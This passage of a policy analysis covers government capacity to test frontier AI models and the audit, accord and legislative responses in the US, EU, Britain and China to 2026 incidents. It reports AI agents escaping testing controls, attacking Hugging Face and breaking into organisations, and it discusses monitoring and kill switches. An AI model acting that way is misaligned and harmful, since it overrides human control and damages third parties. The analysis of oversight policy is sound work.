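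Computing power is less of a problem while evaluators use a model on the developer's servers. They need their own machines for open-weight models and for tests that the developer shouldn't see. Britain opened a large public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a machine's peak performance doesn't show who has access to it, so Isambard-AI's size doesn't establish how much of it the institute can use.

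### How many releases the staff could cover

Government evaluators don't appear to publish how much staff time a thorough evaluation takes. A rough estimate of their coverage therefore needs some assumptions:

- Five developers each release a frontier model every two months, which makes 30 releases a year.
- An evaluation covers cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, loss of control, and safeguards. Each subject occupies five people for four weeks, the time that the EU's Code treats as enough for most risks. Preparation and writing take another 40 staff-weeks, for a total of 120.
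- Each tester works 44 weeks a year and spends half that time on new models. The rest goes on research, tools and advice to other officials.
- Britain has 100 testers, and the United States and the EU have 30 each. The American figure assumes the same share of technical staff as in Britain, and the European one assumes that three-quarters of a 40-person safety unit can run tests.

| Evaluator | Staff-weeks available | Thorough evaluations a year | Share of releases | Share if an evaluation takes 40 staff-weeks |
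|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2,200 | 18 | 61% | All |
| US | 660 | 5.5 | 18% | 55% |
| EU | 660 | 5.5 | 18% | 55% |

The record allows a partial check on these figures. DSIT says that the British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. That is about a dozen a year since late 2023, fewer than the estimate allows. If the American centre did its roughly 40 evaluations over about two years, it had only about 33 staff-weeks for each. Its typical evaluation must then take much less work than assumed here, or it must have more testers than estimated.

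Timing reduces coverage further, because the testing stage occupies 20 people for four weeks and a team of 30 can therefore handle only one model at a time. If two developers plan launches for the same month, the team must split up, skip one model or ask a developer to wait.

But a government doesn't have to treat every release alike. If only six of the 30 releases were a clear advance on earlier models, a team of 30 people could test nearly all six thoroughly, provided that the launches didn't coincide. A shortage of staff is therefore a good explanation for testing only a sample of models, but a weaker one for missing the most dangerous. Officials may, however, need the developer's own account to identify those models.

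Testing a sample of models can also influence developers whose models aren't tested, as tax inspections do, if developers face a serious penalty and can't predict which models officials will choose. The European company with a €20 billion turnover risks a maximum fine of €600 million. If the AI Office tested 18 percent of models at random, detected every false claim and always imposed the maximum fine, a false claim would cost the company about €110 million on average. Britain would test more than three times as many models in this example, but it can't fine developers. In practice, neither evaluator chooses models at random.

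### The independence of the American centre

Capacity also includes the independence to report an unwelcome result. A skilled evaluator may find a danger and still be unable to warn anyone if superiors can suppress the finding. Frequent changes of leadership can have a similar effect, because staff learn that they may lose their jobs over a result or a past employer.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of the American centre. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House forced him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of the centre's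 parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also been the centre's acting director. Burns's removal will presumably make other experts more reluctant to leave companies for the centre.

The Associated Press's November account of the centre's informal reporting to the White House came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP that the administration might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought a closer link to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

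White House involvement probably began earlier. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, head of the science and technology policy office. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the administration's decisions on AI.

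This argument has some merit. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's new model only days before the government imposed export controls in June, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what followed. Cabinet members and presidential advisers were more decisive. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, which Transformer counts as one of the institute's strengths.

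The two bodies therefore differ mainly in whether they publish their results, not in how close they are to political leaders. The British institute still publishes some of its results, while the American centre stopped when the White House told it to. If the centre now says nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no danger or was instructed to keep quiet.

European and British officials also have reasons to avoid conflict with AI companies. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to guarantee the AI Office's operational independence. In Britain, a new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according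 to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The conflict of interest is indirect, because the programme is separate from the institute that tests the companies' models, but the government runs both and now has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Britain, the EU and China as tests

Britain doesn't fit the view that governments leave so much to developers because they lack skilled staff. If that were the reason, governments with better staff should demand more. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none from the American centre. Yet of the four, Britain imposes the fewest legal duties on developers.

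A defender could answer that Britain lacks bargaining power, because most of the leading developers are American and might withhold their models from a medium-sized market that made demands. This may well have worried British ministers, but the concern is about access to models, which more testers wouldn't secure.

By contrast, the EU passed its law before it had the staff to enforce it, so a shortage of staff evidently didn't prevent it from writing strong powers into law. About half a year before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 people in the AI Office, about 30 of them working on the AI Act.

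Limited capacity may affect how the EU uses its powers. The AI Office began by requesting documents, which takes far less specialist work than testing a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the office with the Commission team that enforces the EU's rules for online platforms. That team had a larger staff and years of experience in competition law. The AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small, and outside evaluators with the right skills are even scarcer. The capacity view therefore explains the EU's enforcement better than its legislation, although any caution could also stem from the dependence on American technology that the official mentioned.

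China has authority over its providers, and research by Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT shows that some of its state-backed bodies have the skills to test frontier models. But there is no public sign that officials require developers to pass such tests. Without staff figures, we can't rule out a shortage of specialists. The state did find enough people to review hundreds of chatbots for forbidden content, though, which suggests that priorities explain at least part of the difference. The comparison has limits, because reading answers about politics requires less training than judging whether a laboratory protocol would work.

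The American centre's $10 million also understates what the United States can do. The NSA and its partner agencies run the classified cyber tests, and their resources are secret. According to Hindustan Times, a national security memo in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre. At least for cyber risks, Washington seems to have people who can do the work and to have moved it to another part of government.

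### Whether capacity is a choice

A lack of legal authority is a poor explanation for why governments do not do more. Governments lack that authority only because legislatures have not passed a law granting it, so the explanation is circular. Critics make much the same argument about staff, since legislatures decide how many testers to pay for.

The American figures support them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the departments and agencies the bill covers, about 8,000 times the centre's yearly allocation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up with secure computing facilities, then $67 million to $155 million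 a year to run. Even if both of the highest estimates fell in the same year, the total of $430 million would be about half a percent of the bill.

Congress has considered smaller increases. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a measure to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the measure would raise the funding to $20 million, the most a House rule allowed. A wider draft bill would have authorised $100 million, but was unlikely to pass because of a separate dispute over whether to override state laws.

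Britain increased its funding quickly after the summer's security incidents, announcing an additional £120 million for its institute on 24 October (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). That is roughly $160 million, or 16 years of the American centre's present allocation. Industry opposition doesn't easily explain the difference either, because OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and techUK, a British trade association, had asked for more funding for the institute.

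Defenders of the capacity view reply that governments can't quickly turn money into expertise. The AI Office had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Pour Demain, a policy group cited in Lawfare, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, which is far off for a technology that changes every few months.

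Some of the science needed for testing is also missing, so hiring more people to run the old tests wouldn't be enough. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way.

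Contractors can help, and outside auditors could do some of the checking, but they need time too. The American centre announced a partnership with Scale AI, a private company that builds evaluations, in February 2025. The partnership's first benchmark, 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses, appeared more than a year and a half later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's policy chief said the company could repeat the work in other fields and give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". That would increase the number of tests, but officials would still need enough expertise to judge them.

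Access is harder still to buy. The EU waited months for Mythos, and an official told AFP that the same problem could arise again.

The reply is persuasive about the first year or two, but the British institute's growth makes it a weaker explanation for 2026. The institute launched in 2023 and had about 250 people by August 2025. Its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The AI Office recruits only EU citizens, pays on rigid scales and faces pressure to balance nationalities among its staff. The EU also chose its rules, and could have relaxed some of them for a small technical unit.

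Governments could not all have copied Britain at the same time, because they recruit from the same small group of people. In 2025, for example, at least two people left the AI Office for the British institute. Sharing tools would let the available staff do more. The British institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and the World Internet Conference report recommends making tools and standard methods available to more countries.

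Britain could give its institute a legal right to demand models for testing without first hiring many more testers, since the institute already tests the leading developers' models with their consent.

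## How governments responded to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The developers' safeguards had failed, and no government test had caught the problem. Governments could now see a weakness in relying on developer self-assessment and state testing, so their responses are evidence of why they had chosen that approach.

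| Explanation | If it is right, governments should now | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | Repair the part that failed, which was control over models inside the company before release | New rules on other subjects, or none |
| Industry influence | Adopt only changes that large developers accept | A binding duty that large developers opposed |
| Shared experts | Adopt the same new clause in several places, with the same people behind it | Different remedies with no common source |
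| Lack of capacity | Hire testers, or hand the checking to private auditors | Governments that have testers but still leave the decisions to developers |

These expectations overlap. A rule on private audits could fix the weak part, suit the companies, be spread by the experts and spare the state from hiring staff. Suppose such a rule had an 80 percent chance of appearing if industry influence were the main cause, and a 70 percent chance if a lack of capacity were. After seeing the rule, someone who had thought the two causes equally likely would raise the probability of influence to only 53 percent. Knowing whether the audit is compulsory, who chooses the auditor and who objected is more informative.

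A measure that was already under way in June was not a response to the July incidents. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in the American debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. In May, Illinois lawmakers passed S.B. 315, which requires a yearly audit, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

| Change | Status in December 2026 | Main supporters | Under way before July? | Expectation it fits best |
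|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits in Illinois | Law; the duty starts in 2028 | State legislature | Yes | None, since it came first |
| California's laws on auditors | Law, but no duty to have an audit | Fathom (a nonprofit), OpenAI | Yes | Shared experts, lack of capacity |
| Governor Newsom's order of 18 September | Executive order; its toughest ideas are only proposals | Newsom | No | Sound design |
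| White House accord | Promise | President Trump and six companies | No | Industry influence |
| Evaluators inside companies | Promise by two developers, proposal by Hungary | Anthropic, OpenAI, Hungary | No | Sound design, shared experts |
| FRONTIER Act in Congress | Proposal | Members of both parties, policy and auditing groups | Mostly | Shared experts |
| November revision of that bill | Proposal; full text unpublished | Representative Trahan | No | Sound design |
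| More money or staff for British and EU testers | Government decisions, no new law | British government, European Commission | No | Lack of capacity |
| US–China channel for incidents | Agreement between governments | Both governments | No | Sound design |

### Outside audits

The Illinois law has the strictest audit rule in this table because it alone requires a developer to hire an auditor. Legislators passed it before July, so the rule can't be a reaction to the incidents.

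Newsom signed California's two laws, S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, on 9 September. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI rules must first join a state register, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. S.B. 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for private bodies that the state has recognised as fit to assess AI systems, called independent verification organisations.

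The laws include rules to keep auditors independent. An auditor may not examine its own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These rules address the problem Coglianese and Lazer identified, that an auditor may be lenient with a paying client. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote A.B. 1405, which regulates the auditors, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. A company may choose to, because an audit can help reduce its legal liability.

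S.B. 813 was not a response to the events of July either, since a state senate committee had approved it by ten votes to none in April 2025. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, which promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The title of the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer mentions the commission, and an existing agency now runs what the California State Senate calls a "voluntary flexible framework". We would expect a state that is short of experts to rely on private verifiers instead of a new public body, but a state that wanted to avoid a fight might do the same.

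Newsom's executive order of 18 September is a better test because he wrote it after the incidents. In it, he brings some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and asks an expert group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of on-site verifiers at frontier developers and a government-verified "kill switch". The vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The order returns to that idea, which California's legislators had given up, but doesn't make it a requirement.

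The companies and their trade groups took different positions. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. In June it had supported a federal draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). OpenAI supported the California bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. It gave up little by supporting the two state laws, since they don't oblige it to do anything. The laws are therefore compatible with the influence view, even though they passed over a major trade association's opposition.

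### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
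- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The first layer responds directly to what happened in July, when models gained access to systems they should not have reached. The other three would fill gaps, since most of the independently graded frameworks scored zero on internal audit. If the companies keep these promises, the accord would fix much of what failed.

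But these steps are only promises. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the government a right to see the findings. The accord mentions turning the steps into law only as something that may make sense "over time". Asking companies to supervise themselves more carefully, with no penalty if they don't, is close to what we would expect if the influence view were right.

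It is less clear that the companies insisted on a voluntary accord. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules less than three weeks earlier, and Trump had opposed regulation throughout his term, so his own preference is a simpler explanation. But OpenAI may have risked little by asking for a binding law that the president was certain to refuse. Until Congress comes close to passing such a law, it will be hard to tell which explanation is right.

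Officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might apply. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said on 1 December that lawmakers first needed to define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His argument is correct, because an auditor without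 a standard can confirm that a company has a procedure but not that the procedure is good enough. Trade groups can also use the argument to delay audits.

Voluntary coordination may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors on how to run their businesses. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A company that wants common limits therefore has a legal reason, as well as a competitive one, to prefer that a government impose them.

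### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay committing the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Newsom issued his order six days after the essay was published. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

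The idea suits this failure because tests shortly before a launch come too late to prevent accidents during development. Someone working inside the company might notice that supposedly isolated agents are exchanging thousands of messages if they can read the logs, but they would also need someone to report it to.

The same clause appears in California, in a Hungarian proposal and in two companies' promises, as we would also expect if a small group of people were supplying the ideas. But there is no record yet of who suggested it to whom. The incidents may be enough to explain the similarity, since anyone who read about an attack that began inside a company might think of putting an inspector there. In the United States, at least, a company publicly committed to the idea before any government took it up, so this could also become another case of officials adopting an industry template.

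The versions differ in who employs the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI would invite third parties, but could usually withdraw the invitation because it is voluntary. California would use state-recognised verifiers. Hungary's teams would be public officials or work for them, and would have a right to enter if a law backed them.

Martino Lena points out that Anthropic promised to admit other outside evaluators only days after it had not given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1. She acknowledges that Anthropic could have made both decisions in good faith. Even so, no British or federal American law gave officials a say in either decision.

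### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. In a statement from Trahan's office, one co-sponsor presented the bill as a response to the agents' escape that week. But most of the bill probably predates the incident, because the sponsors had spent seven weeks revising their June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that the draft already included licensed auditors, six-monthly audits and $300 million over three years for the federal testing centre.

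The bill has three tiers, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, reports on internal use |
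| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test covers a company that has invested billions but sells little, which California's $500 million revenue test does not. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time. It judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This standard is vague, but no American state has set any such standard of acceptable risk. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

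The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models. The bill would give it a power designed for this purpose but make it harder to use other laws instead, a limit developers might welcome.

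The bill's penalties are also larger than California's. In the earlier example, a safeguard delays a release by a month and costs the developer $300 million. Under the bill, a single continuing violation could cost up to $1 million a day, or $30 million after a month and $365 million after a year. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, so a month of disobedience would cost as much as the safeguard, and deliberate disobedience would be a crime.

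The bill also comes closer than S.B. 53 to covering what happened in July. According to its summary, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident even if no one is killed or injured. But the sponsors dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers, which the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes. The omission is strange after an incident inside a developer, where an employee might be the first to know.

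Nine organisations, none of them an AI developer, praised the bill in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although he had judged the June draft harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. Fathom, the source of California's S.B. 813, also supported the bill. Fathom (2026) says it developed the verification model and works with policymakers across the country to put it into practice. Its promotion of the same verification model in Sacramento and Washington is the strongest evidence in the record for the shared-experts view after July.

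The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. It targeted the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, worried that state duties might lapse before the federal ones were ready.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. It would also extend incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

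Of the proposals, the revision most clearly goes against industry's wishes, because a single national rule had been the trade associations' main demand, and Schruers still wanted one in December. If Congress passed the floor over their objections, that would be important evidence against the influence view. The proposal alone is not, because a member of the House can put any provision in a bill that may never reach a vote.

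### The new Congress and its other bills

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, where a few seats were still open. Overriding a presidential veto with every member voting would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans would have to join. Obernolte's support therefore matters more than the size of the Democratic majority suggests. The FRONTIER Act must also be reintroduced, because bills lapse at the end of a Congress. At the December panel, Utah's Doug Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive federal law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one.

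Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes other, quite different proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu would require a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. Senator Mark Warner would have NIST, the parent of the federal testing centre, lead a process to test and verify models. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of AI hacking sue the developers.

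After July, legislators again took up licensing, state testing and liability, all of which had been alternatives to self-assessment in 2023. This variety counts against the idea that a few experts control which policies are considered. Individuals do still carry some ideas from one legislature to another. Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53, won a seat in the U.S. House in November and is proposing independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections, two features that were removed or narrowed as S.B. 53 went through the California legislature.

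### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Commission mainly responded that its law already covered the problem. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP in an article carried by The New Indian Express that the rules were "fully fit for purpose". Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, countered that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development, and pointed out that the EU had shelved its plans for AI liability rules. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

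If Regnier is right, the EU could act against a developer whose agents escaped from a test and attacked a European company, and its law has no gap to fix. The legislators' reading implies that the strongest of the four legal systems studied here does not cover the part that failed in July. No public case has settled the question. The Commission has added staff to the AI Office, as the capacity view would lead us to expect. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also proposed talks with the main developers about how to "pace" the technology, the same verb Amodei had used in his essay.

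Britain gave its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, but the money doesn't bring a right to see models such as Mythos 5.1. If a shortage of testers were the only obstacle, the government would by now have had good reason to write that right into law, so the funding supports the capacity view less than it first seems to.

China's clearest addition was the voluntary open-weight framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI. It deals mostly with the release of model weights, which was not the problem in July. Concordia AI had also helped write Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework the year before, so a small group of specialists seems to be spreading the frontier-safety approach in China too.

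In November, the exchange of testing practices in the US–China dialogue was still only expected. The direct channel for incidents could help if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because the victim may notice the attack days before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. But the developer has to know about an incident before its government can warn anyone.

### What would separate the explanations

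The explanations can all be true at once, partly because they answer different questions. In California, Fathom supplied the idea of licensed verifiers. A shortage of public experts made private ones attractive, and OpenAI could support the laws because they did not compel it to hire anyone. The July incidents then gave Newsom a reason to bring the deadlines forward. Removing any one of these might have changed the result, so asking which was the "real" cause would be a mistake. We can still ask how much each contributed, and some events in the next year or two would help:

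- **A federal floor.** If OpenAI and Anthropic campaign for a binding law that leaves stricter state laws in force, their calls for regulation were sincere. If they support it only while it overrides the states, the influence view gains.
- **A British right of access.** Britain already has the testers and now has more money. If it still has no legal right to demand models once the money is spent, a lack of staff can't be the reason.
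- **An audit with a bad result.** A company that delays a profitable release because of its auditor's findings would support the sound-design view. One that replaces the auditor would support the critics.
- **The drafting record.** The California committee's note on opposition concerns was valuable because it gave a reason for particular changes. Similar notes on the FRONTIER Act could show whether Fathom, the developers or the incidents led to a clause.
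- **A remedy from outside the circle.** If Chinese regulators began requiring on-site evaluators without contact with the people promoting the idea elsewhere, independent problem-solving would be more likely than copying.

None of these observations would show whether the rules work. Judging the rules by their origin would be the genetic fallacy, applied to laws instead of claims. An audit rule could prevent a disaster or produce thousands of pages that nobody reads, whether it came from a self-interested developer or from disinterested experts.

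Knowing where a rule came from helps us decide where to look for faults. If the companies shaped an audit clause, it makes sense to check first who chooses the auditor and who sees the report. But to judge whether audits work, we would need to know whether auditors find dangers that developers missed, whether developers then act on them, and whether serious incidents become rarer.

The effect of Illinois's audits will be difficult to establish. Bennear could use factories in other states for comparison, but the large AI developers sell the same models in every state, so there will be no unaffected group. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but there may be only a handful of each. If Illinois published what its auditors found and what the companies changed afterwards, outsiders could at least judge the audits case by case.
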